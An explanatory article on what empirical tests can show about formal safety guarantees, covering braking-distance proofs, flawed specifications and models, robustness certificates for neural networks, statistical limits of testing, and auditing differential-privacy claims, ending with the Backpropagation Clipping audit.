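# What it means to empirically test a claimed formal safety guarantee

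## What a formal safety guarantee asserts

A formal safety guarantee is a mathematical proof that, under stated conditions, a system has a stated property, such as never hitting an obstacle or never leaking one user's data to another. Engineers have obtained such proofs for compilers, operating-system kernels, cryptographic libraries and air-traffic software, and in a more limited form for neural networks. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems (Extended Version)* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) surveys more than thirty systems with such proofs, most of them in use.

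A proof concerns a description of a system. The actual system, made of physical parts and other people's code, can depart from that description, so developers and outside researchers still test, audit and attack systems that come with proofs. Interpreting those tests requires knowing what the proof covers, which is always a conditional claim. Huang and colleagues describe any success in verification as relative, since a program is checked against a particular specification under particular hypotheses. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) reduces most proved properties to the form "assuming Y is true, X is also true".

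### A theorem about braking

Suppose a car is driving at speed v towards a stationary obstacle. Its brakes engage after a reaction time t and then slow it at a constant rate b. The car travels vt during the reaction time. It travels another v²/(2b) while braking, because it takes v/b seconds to stop and its average speed during that time is v/2. So if the initial gap is larger than vt + v²/(2b), the car stops before it reaches the obstacle.

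With v = 20 m/s (72 km/h), t = 0.5 s and b = 8 m/s², the car travels 10 m before braking and 25 m while braking, 35 m in all, so the theorem applies if the car starts 36 m from the obstacle. If rain reduces the tyres' grip and b drops to 4 m/s², the braking distance doubles to 50 m and the total rises to 60 m. A car that starts 36 m away then hits the obstacle at almost 14 m/s (50 km/h).

The theorem is still true, but for b = 4 it requires a larger gap than the car had left. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, separate deductive claims, which follow from axioms and concern abstractions, from inductive claims, which rest on observation and concern the world. The wreck refutes the belief that this car brakes at 8 m/s² on this road, but no observation can refute a sound proof. Many people think such proofs promise more than this. In February 2018, Murray and van Oorschot counted over 8,300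 web pages that mention seL4, an operating-system kernel known for its proofs, alongside words like "unhackable" or "bug free", although the project's own FAQ explains why the proofs don't support such claims.

A wet-road figure of 4 m/s² is, if anything, optimistic. The British Highway Code's *Driving in adverse weather conditions (226 to 237)* puts wet stopping distances at double the dry ones or more, here at least 70 m, and warns of ten times the dry distance on ice and snow. For road design, the Texas road manual, in TxDOT's *4.11 Sight Distance*, recommends a pessimistic 11.2 ft/s² (about 3.4 m/s²), because about 90 percent of drivers brake harder than that. At that deceleration, the same car would need about 69 m.

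Pessimistic assumptions can make a safety rule impractical, though. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, computed the safe gap for one car following another at 25 m/s under various assumptions about both cars' brakes. The gap ranged from 1.4 m to 727 m. A rule built for the worst case would keep cars more than half a kilometre apart even on a dry summer day.

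### From the theorem to the running system

Braking force is only one of the things that must be right for the theorem to protect anyone. The links below start with what people want and end with the program that checks the proof.

| Link | What it is | In the braking example |
|---|---|---|
| Intended safety | What people want from the system, usually in ordinary words | Nobody gets hurt |
| Specification | The precise statement of the property that the proof establishes | The front of the car never reaches the obstacle |
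| Model | The mathematical description of the system and its surroundings to which the proof applies | A point on a straight line that keeps speed v for t seconds and then slows at rate b; an obstacle that stays put |
| Assumptions | Conditions that the proof takes as given | b is at least 8 m/s², t is at most 0.5 s, the measured gap is the real gap |
| Implementation | The program and machinery that do the work | The brake-control software and the brakes |
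| Trusted computing base | Code, tools and hardware that must work correctly but that nobody has proved correct | The compiler, the processor, the radar's software |
| Verifier | The program that finds or checks the proof | A theorem prover that accepts the braking argument |

A premise is anything that must be true for the guarantee to apply to the real car. The assumptions must hold, the model must accurately describe the car and the road, the specification must capture what people wanted, and the verifier must not accept false proofs. If the proof covers only the model, someone also has to show that the software behaves like the model.

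The trusted computing base is easy to underestimate. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) include the specification in it, and note that every machine-checked guarantee is valid only as long as this base is correct. Huang and colleagues traced every tool and component used by HACL\*, a cryptographic library with proofs of correctness and security. The only verified components they found were the library itself and one compiler, CompCert. The operating system, the standard C library and the proof tools were all taken on trust. The seL4 developers publish their own list of assumptions in *What the Proofs Assume*. It includes about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, and hardware that works as the model predicts. They see this list as an advantage, since a sceptic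 can examine a few specific pieces instead of many thousands of lines.

The other end of the chain is a choice about what to prove. In the framework that Zave and Michael Jackson published in 1997, requirements describe only the environment. For a car, that means roads and other drivers, over which its software has little control. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a maker of driving systems, wanted to guarantee zero accidents. They could not, because a car with traffic on every side can do nothing if a neighbour swerves into it. So they chose a weaker property, that the car never *causes* an accident, and built a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) around it. The choice is defensible, but a passenger may take a safety guarantee to mean zero accidents.

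### A wrong specification and a wrong model

Now suppose the obstacle is a moving car. The follower needs a distance of vt + v²/(2b) to stop, the leader also travels some distance before stopping, and the gap between them has to cover the difference. The RSS following rule has this form, with extra terms for a follower that is still accelerating when the leader brakes. Koopman and colleagues found that the rule is flawed because it compares only the positions where the two cars stop.

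Suppose two cars are driving at 20 m/s, one behind the other. The follower takes half a second to react and can then brake at 8 m/s², while the leader can brake at only 4 m/s². The follower stops in 35 m and the leader in 50 m, so the required gap is zero. But if they are half a metre apart when the leader brakes, they collide at the end of the follower's reaction time, with the follower moving 2 m/s faster. The specification was wrong because it checked only that the follower's computed stopping point was behind the leader's. Koopman and colleagues added the missing condition that the rear car must stay behind the front car at every moment.

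A faulty controller can be proved safe if the model is wrong, even when the specification is right. In *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic*, Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2022) modelled a car that has to stop for stationary obstacles. They made the reasonable assumption that an obstacle never appears too close for braking to prevent a collision. They deliberately used a faulty controller, which checks whether full acceleration for one control step would make the car hit the obstacle, but not whether the car could still stop afterwards.

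If this car starts at rest one metre from the obstacle and accelerates at 1.8 m/s² for a one-second step, it ends the step 10 cm from the obstacle, moving at 1.8 m/s. At normal braking it needs about half a metre to stop, so on a road it would crash. In the model, however, the restriction on obstacles applies again at every step, and it rules out every continuation in which the obstacle stays where it was. In the continuations that remain, the obstacle has jumped further away and the car does not crash. The theorem prover KeYmaera X accepted the safety proof, which is valid under the prover's rules.

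Selvaraj and colleagues also built a version in which the assumptions about the rest of the car are so strong that the safety controller never has to act, and any controller would therefore pass. In the extreme case, the assumptions contradict one another and no behaviour satisfies them. Any statement about all behaviours is then true because there are none, which logicians call vacuous truth. Deleting the controller from the model and trying the proof again is a useful check, because a proof that still succeeds does not depend on the controller.

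People can disagree about how to label a failure, and Computer Things admits that the boundaries are fuzzy. On a wet road, the same failure comes from a wrong model if the engineer wrote b = 8 into the equations as a fixed number, and from a false assumption if the engineer listed "b is at least 8" as a condition. Listing the condition is better practice because a tester can then measure b.

### Soundness and completeness

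A verifier is sound if every property it confirms is true, and complete if it can confirm every true property of the kind it handles. Consider a program in the car that measures the gap and outputs either "safe" or "cannot tell". If it outputs "safe" exactly when the gap exceeds vt + v²/(2b), it is sound and complete for the simple model with a stationary obstacle. If it instead requires a gap of 100 m, then at 20 m/s and b = 4 it is still sound, but it is incomplete because it cannot confirm that a gap of 70 m is safe. A program that omits the reaction time and tests only v²/(2b) is unsound because, on a dry road, it outputs "safe" for a gap of 30 m when the car needs 35 m.

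Designers often give up completeness on purpose. For any useful programming language, no tool can decide the correctness of every program in finite time, so, as Huang and colleagues point out, a failed proof does not show that the program is wrong. Without soundness, however, a verifier's "safe" verdict guarantees nothing.

### Three kinds of guarantee

A deductive proof establishes the braking theorem for all inputs, covering every speed, reaction time and braking rate, which no number of test drives could do. Such proofs take work even when the physics is simple. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked proof for the RSS distance rules. It uses an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true through each control cycle. An automatic procedure for arithmetic could in principle have completed the proof, but the formulas were too complicated for it to finish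 in reasonable time, so the proof had to go through smaller lemmas.

This approach fails when a car finds obstacles with a neural network that labels camera images, because nobody has a formula for what an obstacle looks like. Researchers settle for proving certified robustness, which means that every image within a distance ε of a fixed image x\* gets the same label. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) writes this region as the set of all x with ‖x − x\*‖ ≤ ε. The distance can measure how far pixel values move or how many pixels change. *FocusBranch* (2026) presents a tool that uses the second measure, with a soundness theorem stating that if the tool returns "Verified", no change to ε or fewer pixels alters the label.

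To get such a certificate, a verifier looks for the smallest lead that the correct label's score has over any other label's score anywhere in the region. If that lead is above zero, the label cannot flip. Finding the exact minimum is computationally hard (NP-complete, according to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026)), so many verifiers compute a lower bound that takes less computation. *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (2025) distinguishes complete methods, which find the exact minimum, from incomplete methods, which only bound it. If the true smallest lead is 0.3, a lower bound of 0.1 proves that the label cannot flip, but a lower bound of −0.2 is inconclusive even though the network is robust in that region.

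Such a certificate covers one image and its near neighbours. It does not cover the next frame from the camera or show that the network's label is correct. A network that classifies an image of a white lorry and all its near neighbours as sky can also receive a certificate. Researchers therefore also report certified robust accuracy, which *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) defines as the share of test samples that the network labels correctly and for which ε is a certificate. This share is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, but only over the samples in the test set.

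Probabilistic bounds allow a small chance of failure. Suppose b falls below 8 m/s² on at most one stop in 10,000, and everything else in the model holds. A car at 20 m/s that always keeps more than 35 m then crashes with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000 per stop, and at most 1 in 10 over a thousand stops. The premise is now a frequency, and one measured in Arizona may be wrong in Scotland. Randomized smoothing produces probabilistic certificates for neural networks by adding random noise to many copies of an image and taking a vote among the resulting labels. Differential privacy bounds how much one person's data can shift the probabilities of an algorithm's outputs. A single system can also combine different kinds of guarantee. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a deductive argument for a car's driving decisions and a probabilistic one for its sensors, with a target of one fatality per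 billion hours.

### Two meanings of "certified"

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) calls a network's output "certified robust" if a mathematical check shows that no perturbation up to the stated size can change the classification. This check involves no review by an official. In aviation and car safety, certification means that a product has been assessed against an existing standard, as the seL4 project explains on its page about proofs and certification. Proofs can be part of the evidence, but for the braking car an assessor would also ask about worn pads, wet-track trials and the factory's quality control.

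A standard can call for formal methods without requiring a proof about the code. Common Criteria, an international standard for computer security, requires formal models and proofs at its highest level, but it accepts an informal mapping from the design to the code. By contrast, seL4's proofs cover the code and, on some processors, the binary. ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, recommends "formal verification" for its two highest risk classes, but its definition requires only the specification to be formal. Any analysis against that specification, including testing, satisfies the recommendation.

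## What a test can refute, and what a passed test is worth

When the braking car starts 36 m from the obstacle and still hits it, the theorem remains true, so at least one of its premises must be false. Logic alone does not identify which. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in 1906, arguing that an experiment always tests a group of hypotheses, never one alone. Philosophers call the difficulty of finding the false one the Duhem problem.

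### Finding the false premise

Several faults could explain the crash. A braking rate of 7.5 m/s² instead of 8 would increase the stopping distance to 36.7 m, and a reaction time of 0.6 s instead of 0.5 s would increase it to 37 m. The radar might have reported 36 m when the gap was 34 m, or the compiler might have mistranslated the brake software. Investigators can distinguish these explanations with narrower tests, such as measuring the car's deceleration on the same road, timing the brakes on a bench and checking the radar against a tape measure. Each of these tests also has premises, such as that the accelerometer is calibrated, but they are fewer and easier to check.

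As with the wet road, people can agree on what happened and still disagree about which premise was false. Computer Things gives the example of binary search, which finds an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly checking the middle of the remaining range. Programmers had proved it correct for integers of unlimited size, but many programming languages store integers in a fixed number of bits. To find the middle, a program adds the positions of the two ends and halves the sum. If the ends are at positions 1.2 billion and 1.6 billion, the sum is larger than a signed 32-bit integer can hold (about 2.1 billion), so it wraps round to a negative number and the program looks for an entry that does not exist. Computer Things classes this as proving the wrong property, but accepts that one could equally blame a false assumption that integers never overflow.

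The diagnosis determines what else is in doubt. Worn brake pads affect one car, but a compiler fault could affect every program the compiler has translated, including other verified ones. A false premise does not by itself make a system unsafe. Developers add some assumptions only to make a proof easier, as Computer Things notes, and the code may work well without them.

### The dispute over program verification

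Computer scientists and philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether a proof can establish how a running program will behave. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) argued that even in mathematics, a proof does not by itself settle whether a theorem is true. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues listen to the proof, referees read it, and other people restate, generalise and use the result. Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture was accepted for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw.

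De Millo and colleagues argued that proofs about programs get no such scrutiny because they are long, shallow and dull. They imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code into an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines of proof that nobody will read. They predicted that the verifier would never print "VERIFIED" for a sizable real program.

That prediction was wrong, as the proofs for seL4 and CompCert show, and proof-checking programs now do much of the reading that De Millo and colleagues thought only people could do. Another of their arguments has held up better. People's requirements for a program are informal and the program is formal, so getting from one to the other must involve an informal step, which no proof can cover. De Millo and colleagues also feared that designers would remove safeguards from software they believed to be proved correct. The designers of Euclid, a language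 meant for verification, had made no special provision for handling errors at run time because they expected every Euclid program to be verified.

Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who replied to the paper at the time, later wrote in a note on his *Letter to the Editor* that it made excellent observations but drew some wrong conclusions from them. He thought the paper presented a choice between sensible engineers who ignore verification and naive enthusiasts for it, though he conceded that there were quite a few such enthusiasts.

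Fetzer (1988), in *Program verification*, made a more radical objection. Deduction can establish facts about an algorithm because an algorithm is a logical structure. But a running program is a physical thing with causes and effects, and people can learn how physical things behave only from experience. He concluded that verification as a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility".

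In a furious letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), Ardis, Basili and eight other verification researchers accused Fetzer of attacking a straw man, since he had cited nobody who claimed an absolute guarantee about execution on real hardware. Fetzer answered that he was attacking the position of Tony Hoare, a founder of the field. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but does not apply to physical systems, from relative verification, which applies to them but is not conclusive.

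Critics usually quoted a passage in which Hoare describes programming as an exact science, where pure deduction from a program's text can reveal all the consequences of executing it. The logician Barwise also quoted it in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, his review of the dispute. A reader, Richard Dudley, pointed out that Barwise had left out the words "in any given environment" and that Fetzer had not noticed the omission either. With those words restored, Hoare's claim is conditional on the environment. Barwise replied that "environment" could still mean either the physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them.

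Some of the replies Barwise summarises were calmer. Bevier, Smith and Young argued that a physical logic gate differs so little from its mathematical counterpart that Fetzer's objection is inconsequential, and that anyone who rejects all such models must reject physical science too. Dobson and Randell held that the hypothesis that a program will execute correctly can "never be proven, only falsified", and that a proof shows only that certain kinds of error are impossible. Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, gives a much shorter refutation of the claim that verification is always impossible. In *Fetzer* (2019), he considers a specification that is logically equivalent to "true". Every program meets it, including one running on real hardware, and the proof takes one step. But because nothing can violate this specification, meeting it does not rule out any accidents.

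Barwise's answer is the most useful for deciding what to test. He treats verification as applied mathematics, whose theorems apply to the world only as far as the model fits it. Models of computers are better than most, because people designed the machines and understand them. Models of a system's surroundings and users are much worse, since they may have to cover what people believe, want and can physically do. On this view, a tester with a verified program and a limited budget should spend most of that budget on the surroundings. Fetzer's position turned out to be close to Barwise's, since he wrote in a later online exchange that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics.

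Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, considers the argument valid only against someone who thinks that verification makes testing unnecessary. The developers of seL4 do not think so. Gerwin Klein, one of them, told Paulson that they test code whose correctness the proof assumes, kernel configurations that the proofs do not cover, and how the kernel works with other software. They also test verified code to measure its speed and to confirm that its interface is what they intended.

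### Severity and power

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, argues that a passed test supports a claim when the test is severe, meaning that the result agrees with the claim and would very probably have been different had the claim been false. A test's power quantifies this as the probability that the test would expose a false premise. If a car stops safely with 70 m available, its brakes might still manage only 4 m/s², because at that rate it needs just 60 m. The test therefore has no power to expose a braking rate between 4 and 8 m/s².

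A test's power also depends on which premise is false. Measuring the car's deceleration on a dry track would almost certainly detect worn brake pads, but it could not detect poor braking in the rain.

For many machines and structures, engineers can learn about many untested conditions from one test. A beam that holds ten tonnes will hold five, so they can test it with a heavier load than it will carry in use. Software lacks this continuity. Paulson compares it to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. Some software faults are also extremely rare. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

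Even a very long test can have low power. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* discusses systems in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions vote on each output. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions fail independently, two of them will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But suppose they share some mistakes and fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred-year test lasts 876,000 hours, so it has only about an 8 percent chance of showing a joint failure. Engineers who saw none might conclude that the versions are independent, and would then overestimate the system's reliability several hundredfold.

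Refuting the claim that program versions fail independently can be much easier when they fail often. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, with an average failure rate of 0.07 percent per version. Versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, enough to reject independence at the 99 percent confidence level. Butler and Finelli conclude that such experiments can refute a model of joint failures but can never establish that it is right for extremely reliable software.

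### The bound of three divided by n

Abramson and Pike (2011), in *When Formal Systems Kill*, quote Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but is "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". Statistics can make this more precise. Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5 percent when

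p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If p were any larger, a test of this length would have produced at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time. So 3/n is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure. After 300 perfect stops, a tester can claim a failure rate below 1 in 100, and after 30,000, a rate below 1 in 10,000.

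Safety requirements can be far stricter than this. Littlewood and Strigini give the usual figure for civil airliners as fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. They do not consider this excessive, because it still leaves about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. If each hour counts as a trial, the bound reaches 10⁻⁹ only after 3 billion failure-free hours, which would take about 342,000 years with one copy of the system or 34 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel.

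Other ways of posing the problem give similarly hopeless figures. Butler and Finelli take a requirement of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission, for which the average wait for the first failure on a single copy is 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior (the tester's belief before the test) and updates it on the results. If the tester starts in complete ignorance and sees no failures in t₀ hours, the probability of a further t hours without failure is

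t₀ / (t₀ + t).

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so a tester must observe a billion hours without failure to have even odds of another billion.

Running tests faster than real time helps if the system seldom has to act. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from 1.14 million years to 1.32 years. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs per second, so there are no idle hours to skip. Fixing a bug doesn't help much either, because the repair may introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to become confident that it hasn't except another long run without failures.

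Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider random testing feasible and credible for more modest targets, down to a failure probability of about 10⁻⁴ per demand. A demand is an occasion on which the system has to act.

### Why an adversary breaks the bound

The bound of 3/n holds only if testers draw inputs independently from the distribution the system will meet in use. Littlewood and Rushby require testers to select each case with exactly the probability it has in real operation, and to have a sound way of telling whether the system responded correctly. Results from one setting do not carry over to another. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to convert one figure into the other.

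An adversary chooses inputs instead of drawing them at random. Suppose a program fails on one input in a trillion. Three billion random tests have only a 0.3 percent chance of hitting that input, so the tester will almost certainly see no failures and report a failure rate below one in a billion. That rate is correct for ordinary users, but an attacker who finds the bad input, perhaps by reading the code, can make the program fail every time.

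A proof that covers every input holds regardless of how often each input occurs, so it also holds against an attacker, as long as its premises are true. An attacker may instead try to violate those premises. To learn how a system fares against attackers, testers need methods designed for that purpose, such as red-team campaigns, in which people deliberately search for damaging inputs, or privacy audits with known error rates.

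### Combining a proof with a test

Proofs and tests can be combined with Bayes' rule. Suppose an assessor believes with probability 0.90 that all the premises of a guarantee hold. If they do, the system is certain to pass a test of the proved property. If they don't, it passes with probability 1 − w, where w is the power of the test. After a pass, the probability that all the premises hold is

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.10 × (1 − w)).

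| Power of the test | Probability after a pass | Remaining chance of a false premise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.905 | about 1 in 10 |
| 0.50 | 0.947 | about 1 in 19 |
| 0.90 | 0.989 | about 1 in 91 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | about 1 in 900 |

If a test has a power of 0.05, passing it barely changes the probability that the guarantee holds, however many hours the test took. But a failure reduces that probability to zero whatever the power, provided that the testers set up the test correctly.

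Repeating a test helps only if the repetitions could reveal different things. Passing five independent tests of power 0.5 would raise the probability that the guarantee holds from 0.90 to 0.997. But suppose half of the assessor's doubt concerns worn pads, half concerns wet roads, and every test takes place on a dry track. Passing these tests can remove the doubt about the pads but not the doubt about wet roads, so the probability can never rise above 0.947. A single drive in the rain would then be more informative than a thousand further dry ones.

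### The probability of perfection

A proof is useful in this calculation because it can justify a high starting probability. Littlewood and Rushby developed the idea for systems simple enough that they might contain no dangerous faults. They call such a system perfect if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it runs. Perfection differs from correctness, which is relative to a specification that may be wrong. If all the premises of a suitable guarantee hold, the system is perfect, but if one of them is false, it may still be perfect by luck.

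One of them had helped assess the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The system has two channels, either of which can shut down the reactor. The main channel runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it has no faults, so the requirement was that it fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler.

If both channels were ordinary software, an assessor could not simply multiply their failure probabilities, because a situation that defeats one channel is more likely to defeat the other. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by asking whether the backup is perfect, instead of how often it fails. The system can fail only if the main channel fails and the backup is imperfect. They make the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect backup fails whenever the main channel does. Whether the backup is perfect does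 not vary from one demand to the next, so if both probabilities are known, a failure of the main channel provides no information about it. The probability of system failure on a given demand is therefore at most

p(main channel fails) × p(backup is imperfect).

If the main channel fails once in 1,000 demands and the backup has a 1 percent chance of being imperfect, the product of these probabilities is 1 in 100,000. Assessors must then add an allowance for mistakes that affect both channels, such as a misunderstood safety requirement. Littlewood and Rushby suggest another 1 in 100,000 for these, which doubles the total.

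The same idea helps with a single system that has to work for decades. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, consider software that has no dangerous faults with probability q, and that fails on each flight with probability f if it does have one. The probability of n flights without a failure is

q + (1 − q)(1 − f)ⁿ.

As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but the first stays constant. If q is 0.99, the software has at least a 99 percent chance of completing any number of flights without failing. Reaching 99 percent for 100 million flights based on a failure rate alone would require a rate of about 10⁻¹⁰ per flight, and showing that by testing would take about 30 billion failure-free flights.

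Test flights still matter, because q might be too optimistic or the software might be one of the unlucky 1 percent. Rushby and colleagues calculate that, for q above 0.9, the chance of survival is well above q once at least a tenth of the n flights have been completed without a failure. A thousand test flights therefore support a prediction for about 10,000 flights, far fewer than an airliner type makes in its lifetime. They suggest that aircraft certification already works by in effect approving a small fleet for the first few months and using its flights, with passengers aboard, as a test that can justify a larger one. They proposed asking certifiers whether this explanation is plausible.

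### Where the prior comes from

The obvious objection is that somebody has to choose q. Littlewood and Rushby say that their numbers represent assessors' beliefs, not frequencies in the world. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, think expert judgement will inevitably continue to play a part in such claims. But experts have a poor record here. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that the expensive analyses supporting claims of very improbable accidents "are so often wrong".

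A track record could in principle replace some of the judgement. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all n of its previous uses. If the assessor knows nothing else about the method's success rate, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Even if thirty verified systems had all turned out to be perfect, the probability that the next one is perfect would be only about 0.97, and reaching 0.99 would take 98 successes in a row. The formula also assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure that resemblance. A short test can't make up for a weak prior either. In their example, the target is a median time to failure of a million hours, and the test lasts a thousand hours. To conclude that the system meets the target, the assessor essentially has to believe that it does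 before the test begins.

More powerful tests make the choice of prior less important. Suppose a sceptic gives the premises of a guarantee a probability of 0.5 and its developer gives them 0.9. If the system passes a test of power 0.05, their probabilities rise to 0.51 and 0.905, and they still disagree about whether to rely on the system. If it instead passes a test of power 0.99, their probabilities rise to 0.990 and 0.999.

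## Auditing a privacy guarantee

Differential privacy limits how much an algorithm's output can reveal about any one person in its data. The same limit applies to every attack on the algorithm, so a tester can calculate in advance which attack results would refute the guarantee.

### From the definition to a test

Call two datasets neighbours if they differ in one person's record. A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

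Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D) ∈ S] + δ.

If ε is 0.21 and δ is zero, no output can be more than 1.23 times as likely with someone's record as without it. If ε is 4, the factor is about 55. A small δ, often 10⁻⁵, allows slight exceptions.

Algorithms usually achieve this by adding noise. Suppose a hospital wants to publish the number c of its patients who have some disease. It adds noise so that the probability density of publishing x is proportional to e^(−ε|x − c|). One extra patient changes c by at most 1, which changes this density by a factor of at most e^ε, so the published number is (ε, 0)-differentially private. The largest change one record can cause, here 1, is called the sensitivity of the count. A higher sensitivity would require more noise.

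The usual method for neural networks is DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent). In ordinary training, a program takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient for each one, which describes how changing the network's parameters would change its error on that example. It then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error and repeats with new batches. DP-SGD shortens any gradient longer than a fixed limit (clipping), adds up the gradients in the batch, and adds Gaussian noise proportional to the limit. A formula then gives the ε for the whole training run.

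Now suppose that D′ is D plus one record, and that an attacker looks at a trained model and guesses whether the record was in the training data. Researchers call this a membership inference attack. Let S be the set of models for which the attacker guesses "yes". The true positive rate (TPR) is the probability of a "yes" when the record was there, which is Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]. The false positive rate (FPR) is the probability of a "yes" when it was not, which is Pr[M(D) ∈ S]. The definition then becomes TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, or

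(TPR − δ) / FPR ≤ e^ε.

Any attack with true positive rate TPR and false positive rate FPR gives a lower bound on ε of ln((TPR − δ)/FPR). Suppose someone claims an ε of 0.21, and an attack has an FPR of 10 percent. If the claim is true, the TPR can be at most about 12.3 percent. If the TPR is 30 percent, ε must be at least ln 3, or about 1.1, and the claim is false. Applying the definition to the "no" guesses gives a second lower bound, and auditors use the larger of the two.

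### Why counts need intervals

Auditors can't observe these rates directly, so they train many models on each dataset and count the attacker's correct and incorrect guesses. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis et al., 2022) gives an example of how these counts can mislead. If an attack produces one true positive and no false positives, dividing the true positive rate by the false positive rate suggests that ε is infinite, but two more trials could remove all evidence of a leak.

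Auditors therefore usually calculate Clopper-Pearson intervals. The upper limit for the false positive rate is the highest rate at which there would still be a specified chance, such as 5 percent, of seeing as few false positives as the audit produced. The lower limit for the true positive rate is the lowest rate at which there would still be that chance of seeing as many true positives as the audit produced. Both limits come from the exact binomial distribution, so they are valid even for small counts. Putting them into the formula gives a lower bound on ε with a known level of confidence.

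If an attack produces no false positives in n runs, the upper limit on its false positive rate is about 3/n, the same as the limit on the failure rate of a system that passes all n tests. With 1,000 models per dataset and 95 percent confidence in each rate, even a perfect attack therefore cannot show that ε is above about 5.8. An auditor using this method would need about 9,000 models per dataset to refute a claim that ε is 8.

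The confidence level is also valid only if the auditor chose the attack before seeing the results. If an auditor tried twenty unrelated attacks on a correct algorithm, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64 percent. In practice, auditors often compute a score for each model and report the result for the threshold that gives the highest ε. Neighbouring thresholds give similar results, so the error is smaller than for unrelated attacks, but still substantial. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed earlier audits and found that, without a correction, their lower bounds exceeded the true upper bounds up to four times more often than the stated confidence implied. Valid methods gave lower bounds that were 5 to 93 percent smaller.

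The simplest way to avoid this bias is to choose the attack on one set of runs and measure its success on another. Auditors can also fix a list of thresholds in advance and require higher confidence for each, but this weakens every bound. Dorseuil and colleagues think the bias went unnoticed because most audits were so weak that even inflated results stayed below the proved limit.

### The backpropagation-clipping case

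Tramèr and colleagues used separate runs to audit Backpropagation Clipping, a private training method that Stevens and colleagues had published with open-source code. A network trained with it could recognise handwritten digits with 98.9 percent accuracy at a claimed ε of 0.21 and δ of 10⁻⁵, which would have beaten the state of the art by a factor of 30.

The auditors used MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 images of digits, as D. D′ had one extra image, which they mislabeled and marked with a checkerboard pattern in one corner so that it would leave a strong trace in the model. They tried 25 candidate images, training 1,000 models with each and another 1,000 with none, and kept the image that was easiest to detect. Their attack classified a model as trained on this image if its error on the image was below a threshold. They trained 2,000 more models to choose the threshold, then discarded all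 the models they had trained so far.

The audit itself used 100,000 new models for each dataset. The attack produced 4,922 true positives and 174 false positives, and putting these rates straight into the formula gives an ε of about 3.3. The auditors wanted a chance of error below one in 10 billion, and at that level the intervals allow a true positive rate as low as 4,491 in 100,000 and a false positive rate as high as 274 in 100,000. Therefore

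ε ≥ ln((0.04491 − 0.00001) / 0.00274) > 2.79,

about 13 times the claimed value.

The auditors could not tell from this result whether the proof or the code was wrong, so they read the code. The code averaged the error over each batch of 4,096 images, which divided each image's contribution by 4,096 before clipping. After clipping, one image could still contribute up to the full limit, but the code calculated the noise as if the division came after clipping and had made every contribution 4,096 times smaller. The noise was therefore 4,096 times too small.

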